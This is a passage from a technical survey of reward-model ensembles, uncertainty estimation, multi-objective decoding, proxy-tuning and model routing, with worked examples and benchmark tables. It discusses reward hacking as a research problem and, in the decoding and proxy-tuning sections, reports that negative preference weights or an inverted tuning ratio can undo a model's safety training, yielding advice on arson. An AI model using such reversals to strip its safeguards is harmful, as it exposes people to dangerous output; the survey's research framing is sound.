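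Take ten reward models, of which eight score a response at +1 and two score it at −1. The mean is 0.60. The squared distances from the mean add up to 6.4, and dividing by nine, as is usual for a small sample, gives a variance of 0.71. At β = 1, the average in the formula is

0.8 × e^−1 + 0.2 × e^1 = 0.838

and −log 0.838 is 0.18. The opponent has raised the two dissenting models' share of the weight from 20% to 65%. This lowers the average score to −0.298 and costs 0.474, for a total of 0.176 before rounding.

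| β | Full formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

The two agree closely at β = 10 and roughly at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below −1, which is the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could justify such a result.

It would also lead to bad choices. If all ten models score another response at −1, the variance is zero and the variance rule leaves the score at −1, so the rule would rank a response that every model scored low above one that eight of the ten scored high. The full formula ranks them correctly, giving the first −1 and the second −0.84.

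The variance rule goes wrong here because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which has a long lower tail. At small β, the rule lowers its result to account for terrible scores that the tail allows but no model gave. It also penalises surprisingly high scores. If nine models score a response at 0 and the tenth raises its score from 0 to 1, the rule's result at β = 0.1 falls from 0 to −0.40, while the full formula's result rises slightly.

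Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. This is a good reason to distrust any fine adjustment based on five scores. But in the ten-model example, the variance rule's result falls below every model's score once β drops below 0.22, which suggests using the rule only when β is large relative to the spread of the scores.

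Hahami and colleagues also propose setting λ from the β of the KL penalty, to give developers one less number to tune. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not match. Coste and colleagues reported good results with λ at 0.1 and 0.5, but with their KL penalty of 0.01, the proposal gives a λ of 50. Hahami and colleagues' 2026 paper contains no experiments to show which is better.

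Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic mirror-image formula, β · log E[exp(r/β)], for a developer who is not worried about overoptimisation. It gives the same ten-model response a score of 0.81 at β = 1, above the mean. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training moves towards high scores, so overrated responses turn up more often than underrated ones.

### Cheaper alternatives to a full ensemble

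Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured the cost of several designs, using reward models built on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters.

| Design | Training time | Time to score 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.0 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Mixture of experts | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Mixture of experts, merged into one model | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |

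Several reward models can share most of their network. Ahmed and colleagues used a single language model as the shared part, or backbone, and added three separate scoring layers, called heads. Each head computes its own score from the backbone's internal representation of a response, and the system uses the lowest of the three. In a test with a gold model, this design did about as well as three complete reward models and needed less memory and training time.

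The heads can differ only in how they use the same representation, so they are likely to share any mistakes it contains. In an earlier study, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to a reward model's errors on summaries. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their better result might be due to more varied prompts, but they did not test this.

Instead of combining scores, WARM (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) merges the weights of several reward models trained under different conditions. Hahami and colleagues note that merging gives up the signal that disagreement between the models provides. A merged model gives only one score, so neither the minimum nor the variance rule can be applied to it.

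Fu and Xue's own design also ends with a single model. It starts from a *mixture of experts*, in which part of a layer consists of several parallel blocks, called experts. A small router inside the layer chooses which experts process each token. The team makes eight copies of a block from an ordinary language model. One copy is active for every token, with a fixed weight of 0.75. The router activates two, four or six of the other seven, which share the remaining 0.25. Training on preference pairs makes the copies diverge. The team then averages all eight into one block, keeping the weight of 0.75 for the always-active copy and using 1,000 preference pairs to decide how the other seven share the rest.

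With four or six experts active during training, the merged reward model generally led to higher gold scores than WARM or any of the three ensemble rules. Gold scores still declined after their peak, so some overoptimisation remained. Fu and Xue also had GPT-4.1 nano compare the resulting answering models. The six-expert version beat the mean ensemble on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. The four-expert version lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won.

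These experiments have two limitations. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it may share any bias in those labels. The reward models were also weak. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary single model matched people's preferences 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The mean ensemble reached 55.0% and the six-expert version 57.6%.

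A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate why this is useful with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8.0, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20.0. The high score raises the group's average to 9.0. Since GRPO compares each response with that average, training would make the concise answer less likely.

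Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a middle value and a range for each score. The team uses examples kept out of training to adjust the ranges so that they contain the true score as often as intended, say 90% of the time. Responses with wide ranges have less influence on the answering model. The team reports less reward hacking in tests on three datasets. But the guarantee about the ranges holds only if new responses resemble the examples used for the adjustment. Training with GRPO steadily changes the responses, so the guarantee is weakest where overoptimisation is most likely.

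### Choosing one reward model for each pair

If reward models have different strengths, a system can try to pick the best one for each case without running the others. LASER (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which Wu and Lu describe as the earliest such method they know of, treats the choice as a *bandit* problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler choosing among them learns only what the chosen machine pays. LASER chooses one reward model for a whole batch of prompts, trains the answering model on that reward model's labels, and uses the result to guide the next choice.

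Wu and Lu identify three weaknesses in LASER. Prompts in the same batch may suit different reward models. LASER also starts without information about the models' strengths, so it wastes some early training on poor choices. In their tests, its selection rule, which favours the model with the highest optimistic estimate, often settled on a single reward model after a few batches.

The alternative, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model separately for each pair of responses. Unlike a router that picks an answering model, it can use both responses to make its choice. Its training begins offline, before the answering model's training starts, using a record of how well four small reward models judged 50,402 human-labeled pairs.

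A small language model turns each pair into a list of numbers, and the router learns a list of the same length for every reward model. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives that reward model's strength on the pair. If the pair's list is (1, 2) and the reward model's is (0.3, 0.1), the strength is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The router learns these lists with the Bradley–Terry formula, comparing reward models instead of responses. When one reward model is right about a pair and another is wrong, the first counts as the winner, and training raises its strength relative to the other's. Pairs on which all the models are right, or all are wrong, produce no winner, so the router has a second output that predicts whether each model will be right. This lets it learn from every pair.

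Offline training is not enough, because the answering model soon writes responses unlike those in the 50,402 pairs. BayesianRouter therefore keeps learning by *Thompson sampling*, a method that chooses at random in proportion to what might still turn out to be true:

1. For each reward model, the router keeps a normal distribution over possible lists. The distribution is centred at first on the list from offline training, and its spread represents uncertainty.
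2. When a new pair arrives, the router draws one list at random from each distribution and calculates each reward model's strength.
3. The reward model with the highest strength labels the pair, and the answering model trains on that label using DPO.
4. The router updates the chosen reward model's distribution according to how that training step went. The spread shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Suppose reward model A has an estimated strength of 0.60 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.05, and B has an estimate of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The router will draw a higher value for B about 31% of the time, so it will keep trying B. If B's estimate stays at 0.50 but its standard deviation falls to 0.05, the router will choose it only about 8% of the time. The router therefore tries models whose strength is uncertain and gradually stops using those that prove weaker.

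The fourth step is the weak point because no human label is available during training, so the router measures success by the DPO loss. This loss is low when the answering model already favours the response that the reward model preferred. A reward model could therefore do well by reinforcing the answering model's existing preferences, whether or not they are good.

Wu and Lu checked this part of the method on 2,939 pairs with known labels. With offline training alone, the reward models the router chose labelled 87.9% of the pairs correctly. Adding online updates raised this to 88.2%, while online learning alone reached 85.7%. Nearly all the accuracy therefore came from the human-labelled pairs.

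In the main experiment, the team trained an answering model with labels from each method. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to the starting model's. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval-2, % | GSM8K, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model chosen at random | 58.4 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
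| LASER | 60.5 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| Best single reward model on that test | 61.9 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

A majority vote of four reward models did worse than the best single model on all three tests. A vote gives weak models as much influence as strong ones. However, a developer does not know in advance which model will be best, and voting still did better than choosing a model at random.

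GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval-2 answers, so the 63.2% is not a measure of human preference. On GSM8K and MMLU, which have known answers, BayesianRouter beat the best single model by 1.1 and 0.4 points, respectively. The main results include no margins of error, so such small leads are hard to interpret.

The advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar data. In a separate test of the offline router, Wu and Lu used only pairs that at least one of the four reward models labelled correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%. On held-out pairs from a dataset used to train the router, it scored 90.3%, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On a different dataset, the router scored 87.9% and the best single model scored 87.7%.

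### Are the uncertainty estimates calibrated?

Any method that discounts uncertain scores needs good uncertainty estimates, and calibration is one way to test them. A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response. For example, among all the pairs where it gives the higher-scoring response a 0.8 probability of being preferred, people should prefer that response 80% of the time.

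Calibration also applies to ranges of probabilities. If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the first. If each score could be off by 0.4, that probability could be as low as 0.55 (for scores of 1.6 and 1.4) or as high as 0.86 (for 2.4 and 0.6). The rate at which people actually prefer the first response should fall between those limits.

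The *RewardUQ* team compared four sources of uncertainty estimates on the same data:

- 20 small scoring heads on a shared backbone.
- Eight *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that adjust a shared model throughout its layers.
- A model trained with DPO that scores each response 20 times, with a different random part of its internal representation switched off each time.
- A single scoring layer with a formula that estimates how uncertain its weights are, given the training pairs.

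On RewardBench, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was typically below 10 percentage points for all four. The average error for the ranges was typically below 4 points. These results are encouraging, but a range can have a low error just because it is wide, since a range from 0 to 1 is never wrong. The team had also chosen settings that were well calibrated on a separate set of pairs, and a developer would need to do the same.

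Yang and colleagues therefore ranked the methods with a score that rises with each confident correct prediction and falls with each confident wrong one. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses do not overlap. The single layer with an uncertainty formula scored highest in most settings, but the 20 heads scored higher after training on one of the three datasets.

The starting model made more difference than the choice of method. Uncertainty estimates improved when the team started with a Skywork reward model rather than a general language model, especially for the two methods that train only a scoring layer or heads. Most earlier studies started with general models, so their estimates may have been worse than necessary. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence. The errors in the ranges rose sharply with 20 heads on a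 general model of 32 billion parameters.

All of these measurements used fixed collections of response pairs. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out the next step, in which an answering model trains against the reward model and its responses change. A reward model that is well calibrated on RewardBench may not be well calibrated on those new responses, and checking would require people to label samples of them throughout training.

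## How can a response be adjusted without retraining the models?

An ensemble's reward models are all meant to measure the same thing, so a gap between their scores means at least one is wrong. Reward models can also disagree because they measure different qualities. Suppose a nurse and a worried parent both ask a chatbot how to treat a burn. The nurse wants a full answer, while the parent would rather have a cautious one that explains when to see a doctor. A reward model for helpfulness and another for caution will rank the possible answers differently, and both rankings can be right.

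Training a separate model for every kind of user would cost too much. Several methods instead leave the adjustment until training is over.

### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

*Preference weights* express a user's priorities as numbers that add up to one. With two reward models R₁ and R₂, the weighted reward is

r(x, y) = w₁ · R₁(x, y) + w₂ · R₂(x, y)

The nurse might give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and caution 0.2, while the parent might do the reverse. The table shows how four answers to the burn question might score.

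| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Nurse (0.8, 0.2) | Equal weights | Parent (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Balanced | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Guarded | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Muddled | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each set of weights selects a different answer, but none selects the muddled one, because the balanced answer is better on both qualities. The other three answers form the *Pareto front*. An option is on the front if no other option is better on one quality without being worse on another. The same definition applies to whole models, which are compared by their average scores.

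A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another, and not everyone wants this. Someone might want the most helpful answer that scores at least 5 for caution. Equal weights happen to select that answer here, but they would select the full answer if it scored 11 for helpfulness, even though it scores only 3 for caution.

The direct way to serve many users is to run RLHF once for each set of weights they might give to the qualities of a response. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible sets for two qualities, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

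### Averaging the parameters of tuned models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) reduced this to one training run per quality in *Rewarded soups*. They tuned copies of one starting model, each to a different reward. For each user, they merged the copies into one model by averaging their parameters in proportion to that user's preference weights. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the cautious one, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a merged value of 0.28.

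The method depends on two hypotheses. The first is that an averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the copies do on average. If the two copies score 1.0 and 0.4 for helpfulness, an equal mixture should score at least 0.7. The second is that the mixtures cover the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs that the same training procedure could reach.

The team tested both hypotheses with LLaMA-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For summaries of news and of Reddit posts, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. The mixtures scored better than a straight line between the two copies' scores, as the first hypothesis predicts. To test the second, the team retrained the model for a range of preference weights and measured how far each method's front fell short of an ideal point, so lower numbers are better. The mixtures needed only two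 training runs and came close to the many retrained models, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on news and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

Averaging works here even though averaging two unrelated networks usually destroys what both have learned. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for this usual failure. Some parts of a language model multiply two sets of parameters together. If one model has the values 2 and 3 and another has −2 and −3, both products are 6, so the models behave identically. Averaging the models gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0. Copies tuned from one starting model tend to stay close enough to each other to avoid this problem, but Rame and colleagues note that the first hypothesis fails for models trained from scratch.

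Averaging copies of a model may not work well even when they share a starting point. Shi and colleagues proved that, under the usual KL penalty, the best model for a weighted reward need not be any average of the copies. Later results for soups are also weaker. *OrthAlign* (2025) compared methods on Llama-3 by averaging a harmlessness rate and a win rate for helpfulness. Soups scored 59.8 on one dataset and 63.9 on another, while ordinary DPO scored 69.4 and 65.2.

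In a test on image captions, Rame and colleagues found that averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters. They did not pursue averaging predictions because it meant running both models.

### Mixing next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues developed a method called *multi-objective decoding* (MOD) for adjusting language models' responses without retraining. Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. MOD runs all the tuned models side by side and combines their probabilities at each token.

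The rule for combining them follows from the optimum under a KL penalty. If training has fully succeeded, the model tuned to reward Rᵢ gives each response the probability

πᵢ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Rᵢ(x, y)/β)

Raising each model's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiplying the results gives

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ ∝ π_ref^(w₁ + w₂) · exp((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂)/β)

The preference weights add up to one, so the first factor on the right is π_ref. The right-hand side is therefore the KL-penalised optimum for the weighted reward. The system can find this optimum from the tuned models, without the reward models or the reference model.

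The derivation assumes that the models share a reference model and a value of β. If the cautious model had been trained with half the β, its reward would count double. The derivation also assumes that each model is optimal for its own reward, which is never quite true. Shi and colleagues showed that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the models' log-probabilities, as long as the models stay close to the reference model.

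Take a point in a response where only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The helpful model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, and the cautious model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the products are

A: √(0.7 × 0.2) = 0.374
B: √(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.490

Dividing each product by their sum gives A a probability of 0.43. With weights of 0.8 for the helpful model and 0.2 for the cautious one, the products are 0.545 and 0.365, and A's probability rises to 0.60.

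Ordinary averaging would give token A probabilities of 0.45 and 0.60, which barely differ from the product rule's results. But under the product rule, a single cautious model can almost rule out a token. If the cautious model gave A only 0.001, the product rule would cut A's probability to 0.05, while an equal average would leave it at 0.35.

Shi and colleagues' system chooses the token with the largest product instead of drawing one at random. In this example, it chooses A if the helpful model's weight is above about 0.62, and B otherwise. A small change in the preference weights may therefore leave a response unchanged or change it from that token onwards.

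The derivation holds for whole responses, and MOD only approximates it. The exact rule would require calculating the product for every possible response, and there are far too many. MOD instead works token by token, so it ignores how well the models will agree on later tokens.

Suppose both models give A and B a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. After A, the helpful model writes C 90% of the time and D 10%, and the cautious model does the reverse. After B, both models always write E. With equal weights, the products for the whole responses are 0.15 for AC, 0.15 for AD and 0.50 for BE, so the exact rule starts with A 37.5% of the time. The token-by-token rule starts with A 50% of the time, because the models don't disagree until the second token.

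Shi and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) works with longer pieces of text, combining rewards over reasoning steps instead of over vocabularies. It reports better trade-offs than five other methods that act during generation.

Shi and colleagues tested MOD with a 7-billion-parameter assistant, tuning separate copies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of soups. Retraining still did better at balancing harmlessness and humour. These scores came from reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that, because of overoptimisation, higher rewards alone do not prove that the answers are better.

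Another test used benchmarks instead. In it, MOD combined a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. Soups cannot combine models of different sizes.

| Model, or weights for code, safety and general quality | Code | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
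| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

All three mixtures reasoned better than any single model, but mixing the models with equal weights produced worse code than the weakest of the three models. Because a mixture can perform better or worse than all of its component models, a developer has to test each set of weights before offering it to users.

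The method also creates a safety risk. The weights must add up to one, but one of them can be negative. With weights of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the system gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house. With the same weights, Soups produced only a repeated word. A model tuned to avoid harm also contains information about what harm looks like, and a user who can set the weights freely could reverse the tuning.

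### Steering a large model with a small one

The same algebra makes it possible to adjust a model that is too large to tune or whose parameters are private. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) does this with two versions of a small model, one tuned and one not. At each token, the system calculates

π_large · (π_tuned / π_untuned)

and rescales the results to add up to one. The ratio shows how tuning changed the small model's probability for each token, and the formula applies the same change to the large model. Say the large model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Tuning moved the small model from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8, so the ratios are 0.4 and 1.6. The products are 0.24 and 0.64, and A's probability falls to 0.27.

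With small models of 7 billion parameters, this *proxy-tuning* closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter LLAMA2 and its chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Shi and colleagues point out that proxy-tuning can also handle several rewards. A developer would tune one small model for each reward and combine them using preference weights, which avoids running several large models. Inverting the ratio removes the effect of tuning, and other researchers have used this to get around a large model's safety training.

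### Inferring the weights from the prompt

All these methods need someone to choose the preference weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that users seldom state any, and raises the question of what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. The effect of such weights depends on the reward models' scales. If caution scores typically vary by 10 points between answers and helpfulness scores by only 1, equal weights will select almost entirely for caution, and a user who cannot see the scores has no way to know this.

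The right balance also varies with the question, since caution matters more in advice about treating a burn than in a birthday poem. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small model, called an adapter, to predict the weights from the prompt.

The training data came from existing preference pairs. For each preferred response, the team collected the scores of all the reward models and turned them into weights that add up to one:

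wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / (sum of exp(rⱼ/τ) over all the reward models)

The number τ controls how even the weights are. With τ = 1, scores of 2.0 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harmlessness become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The adapter then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

This assumes that people preferred a response because it struck a good balance, so its scores show what mattered to them. That inference is doubtful. Arithmetic is harmless, so a good answer to a sum will score high for harmlessness, and the formula would give harmlessness a large weight even if the person didn't care about harm. The weights also depend on where each reward model's scores are centred, which is arbitrary because the scores have no natural zero.

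The team used the adapter in two ways. In one, the adapter sets the weights for each prompt while the answering model is trained with RLHF, and users cannot change them. In the other, the answering model is trained to use weights written into the prompt, so users can set the weights themselves or let the adapter set them. Both versions require the developer to tune the answering model, but not again for each user.

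The first version used Qwen-2.5-7B and four reward models, covering instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate % | Arena-Hard, win rate % | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good responses only | 34.0 | 48.5 | 7.71 |
| PPO with a single reward model | 39.5 | 55.3 | 7.81 |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 41.4 | 44.2 | 7.20 |
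| Four rewards, weights from the adapter | 47.3 | 63.5 | 7.93 |

The adapter's weights did much better than equal weights, but equal weights were a weak baseline, since the model did worse with them than with imitation alone on two of the three tests. The gain over PPO with a single reward model, 8 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, is a fairer measure.

Liu and colleagues tested the second version on an assistant task, with harmlessness and helpfulness weighted equally. Soups had average reward scores of −0.11 for harmlessness and 0.93 for helpfulness. An earlier method that writes desired scores into the prompt reached 0.34 and 2.00, and the new method reached 0.57 and 2.10. Most of the improvement in helpfulness over soups therefore came from training a model to follow instructions about trade-offs, which the earlier method already did.

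Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of prompt-specific weights, but it does not establish that they are better. It gives a lower bound on the loss under fixed weights and a smaller lower bound on the loss under the adapter. The adapter's actual loss could still be larger, so the case for the adapter rests on the experiments.

Weights can also change while the system writes. *MATO* (2026) keeps a running total of each reward over the text so far, then raises the weights of neglected preferences and lowers those of dominant ones. This could work against a user like the nurse, who wants helpfulness to dominate, so MATO includes a setting that limits how far the weights can move from the user's own.

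Testing whether a system serves all preferences equally well is difficult. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures the gap between the best-served and worst-served sets of preference weights, but warns that a model that ignores these weights can also have a small gap.

### Picking an expert for each token

Fixed preference weights suit trade-offs between qualities such as helpfulness and caution. But when models have different skills, the best model may change from one token to the next. For example, an answer about a program may need a coding model for the code and a general model for the explanation.

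Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FUSIONROUTE*, built a router that picks a specialist for each token, whereas most routers pick one model for a whole query. The FusionRoute router is itself a language model. It also has its own opinion about the next token, which the system multiplies by the chosen specialist's probabilities:

π_final ∝ π_expert · π_router

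Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Brazil is" and the chosen specialist gives "Rio" a probability of 0.5, "Brasília" 0.3 and "Salvador" 0.2. The router gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The products are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum gives "Brasília" a probability of 0.64. If every specialist had ranked a wrong city first, choosing among their top tokens could not have produced the right one.

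Xiong and colleagues give a more general argument for why picking alone is limited. Picking works well if, after every possible beginning of a response, at least one specialist would add a good next token. This has to hold even for beginnings unlike anything in the router's training data. The team proved that it is not enough for the specialists to perform well only on good beginnings.

The proof uses tasks in which every sequence of picks looks equally promising for the first half of a response, but only one leads to a point from which the specialists can finish well. The router has access to how well an ideal writer could still do from each point, but this doesn't help, because an ideal writer could recover from any of them with tokens that no specialist would choose. With three specialists and a response of 20 tokens, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to make the first ten picks. For any router,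 some version of the task limits its expected reward to 12 out of a possible 20. This worst-case result doesn't show how often real routers get stuck.

The router trains in two stages. It first learns from 200,000 example responses to predict the next token and to choose the specialist most likely to produce it. Only tokens on which the specialists disagree are used to teach this choice, because any specialist can predict an easy token such as a comma. The second stage uses preference pairs and a version of DPO in which the specialists stay fixed. The router changes most where the specialist does not already favour the preferred response, so it learns mainly to correct the specialist's weaknesses. Preference training tended to make the router worse at choosing specialists, so the team excluded the part that makes this choice from the preference updates and mixed in more example responses.

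The main experiment combined three Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly on three of the five tests and the average for all five.

| System | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Instructions (IFEval) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 86 | 37 | 31 | 42.6 |
| Code specialist | 52 | 66 | 48 | 43.0 |
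| Instruction specialist | 74 | 52 | 67 | 51.2 |
| Best parameter merger | 82 | 39 | 35 | 42.4 |
| One model with the same two kinds of tuning | 75 | 58 | 72 | 53.6 |
| FusionRoute, picking only | 82 | 56 | 65 | 52.2 |
| FusionRoute, with correction | 82 | 63 | 69 | 56.6 |

Picking alone did worse on average than tuning a single model, but adding the correction more than made up the difference. This agrees with the theory, although the version with correction also had an extra stage of training. Xiong and colleagues write that FusionRoute matches or exceeds the specialists in their own fields, but in their results it scores slightly lower than them on mathematics and HumanEval. The HumanEval gap is 3 points, or about five of the 164 problems.

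With smaller Gemma-2 models, FusionRoute averaged 42.6%, compared with 39.4% for the single tuned model. A simpler method, in which each specialist writes a full answer and a reward model picks one, reached 40.8%.

### Cost and access

The methods move the expense to different places.

| Method | Training | Models run for each token | Access to the answering models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | One run for each set of preference weights | One | Parameters |
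| Rewarded soups | One run for each quality | One | Parameters, with the same architecture and starting model |
| Multi-objective decoding | One run for each quality | All the tuned models | Next-token probabilities, with the same vocabulary |
| Proxy-tuning | One run on a small model | One large and two small | Next-token probabilities, with the same vocabulary |
| Preference Orchestrator | An adapter, then tuning of the answering model | One | Parameters |
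| FusionRoute | Two stages for the router | The router and one specialist | Next-token probabilities, with the same vocabulary |

None of these methods avoids training altogether. *MAVIS* (2025) argues that even soups and multi-objective decoding require several expensive training runs before anyone can adjust a response. The runs are worthwhile when many users want different trade-offs, but a developer with only two kinds of user could simply train two models.

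Soups need the fewest computing resources to run once the copies exist, but every new set of weights produces a different model. A service that averaged parameters separately for each user would have to store or rebuild many models, so a few preset mixtures are more practical. Multi-objective decoding can change the weights for each request while keeping the same models loaded. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory it needs by storing the tuned versions as small adapters on one shared model, though each version must still calculate its own probabilities.

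None of the methods in the table work with a commercial service that returns only finished text. The developer can still use best-of-n, with the weighted reward as the score. The nurse and the parent could then get different answers from the same five drafts, if the model wrote at least one full draft and one cautious one.

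## How does a router learn from people which model should answer?

Best-of-n generates several drafts and discards all but one. A router avoids this extra computation by choosing a model before any of them has written an answer, but it must predict from the prompt alone which model will answer best. It can base that prediction on votes from people who have compared the models' answers.

### Deciding before or after the first answer

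Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, survey the field and sort systems partly by when they choose which model should answer. Routers choose before any model writes, and cascades choose after a small model's first attempt.

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per answer, a large one costs 20, and the small model is good enough for 70% of prompts. A perfect router would cost 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units per prompt on average. A perfect cascade would cost 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.0, because it runs the small model on every prompt. The cascade costs only slightly more because the small model is cheap.

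Many working systems combine the two. BEST-Route, a system in the survey, estimates how hard a prompt is, then may have a small model write several drafts and return the one that a reward model scores highest. It uses a larger model only when the small model's best draft seems unlikely to be good enough.

### RouteLLM: predicting when the strong model will win

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They kept about 65,000 of an initial 80,000 votes, covering 64 models. The average pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes, too few to learn from, so the team grouped the models into ten tiers by their Arena ranking. They called models in the top two tiers strong and those in the third weak. They kept each prompt and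 the winner but not the answers, since a router doesn't have them when it picks a model.

The router learns from these votes to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer would win. It sends a query to the strong model if the estimate reaches a threshold α, and to the weak model otherwise. If the estimate is 0.55 for a birthday poem and 0.85 for a mathematical proof, then with α = 0.7 the poem goes to the weak model and the proof to the strong one. Raising α to 0.9 sends both to the weak model and saves money, while lowering it to 0.5 sends both to the strong model.

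The team tried four ways of making the estimate. *Matrix factorisation*, a method from film recommendation systems, was the most successful overall. It scores each model by combining a list of numbers for the model with another list for the prompt, much as BayesianRouter does with reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the two models' scores into a probability.

To judge the result, Ong and colleagues defined the share of the performance gap recovered:

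(router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong one 80 and the router 76, the router recovers 16 of the 20 points between the two models, a share of 0.8. Always using the strong model gives a share of 1 but saves nothing, so the team also measured how many prompts had to go to the strong model to reach a given share. The measure becomes unstable when the two models' scores are close. If they score 78 and 80, an error of one point in the router's score changes the share by 0.5.

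The main tests used GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table shows the percentage of prompts that had to go to GPT-4 to recover half the gap, so lower is better.

| Test | Random choice | Best router, human votes only | Best router, with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 49.0 | 25.3 | 13.4 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 50.1 | 45.0 | 35.4 |
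| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.0 | 53.6 | 33.6 |

Human votes alone halved the number of GPT-4 calls on MT-Bench's open-ended questions but were almost useless on the other two tests. Ong and colleagues attribute the weak results to the prompts, since Arena users seldom submit anything like an MMLU question. For MMLU, the team added about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data. For MT-Bench and the third test, it added about 120,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, which cost around $700. A language model also grades MT-Bench, so some of the improvement there may come from learning which answers such a judge rates highly.

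*RouteLLM* puts GPT-4's price at $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral's at $0.24. Sending 13.4% of prompts to GPT-4 and the rest to Mixtral would cost about $3.50 per million tokens, a seventh of the price of using GPT-4 for everything, but would lower the MT-Bench score from 9.3 to 8.8. The paper's own estimate of a 3.66-fold saving compares the router with random routing at the same score.

The same routers also worked, without retraining, for choosing between two Claude 3 models and between two Llama 3.1 models. They had evidently learned which prompts need a strong model, regardless of which model fills that role. This makes them easy to reuse, but a router that only predicts whether a prompt needs a strong or weak model can't choose between two equally strong models that are good at different tasks.

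### Prompt-to-Leaderboard: a ranking for every prompt

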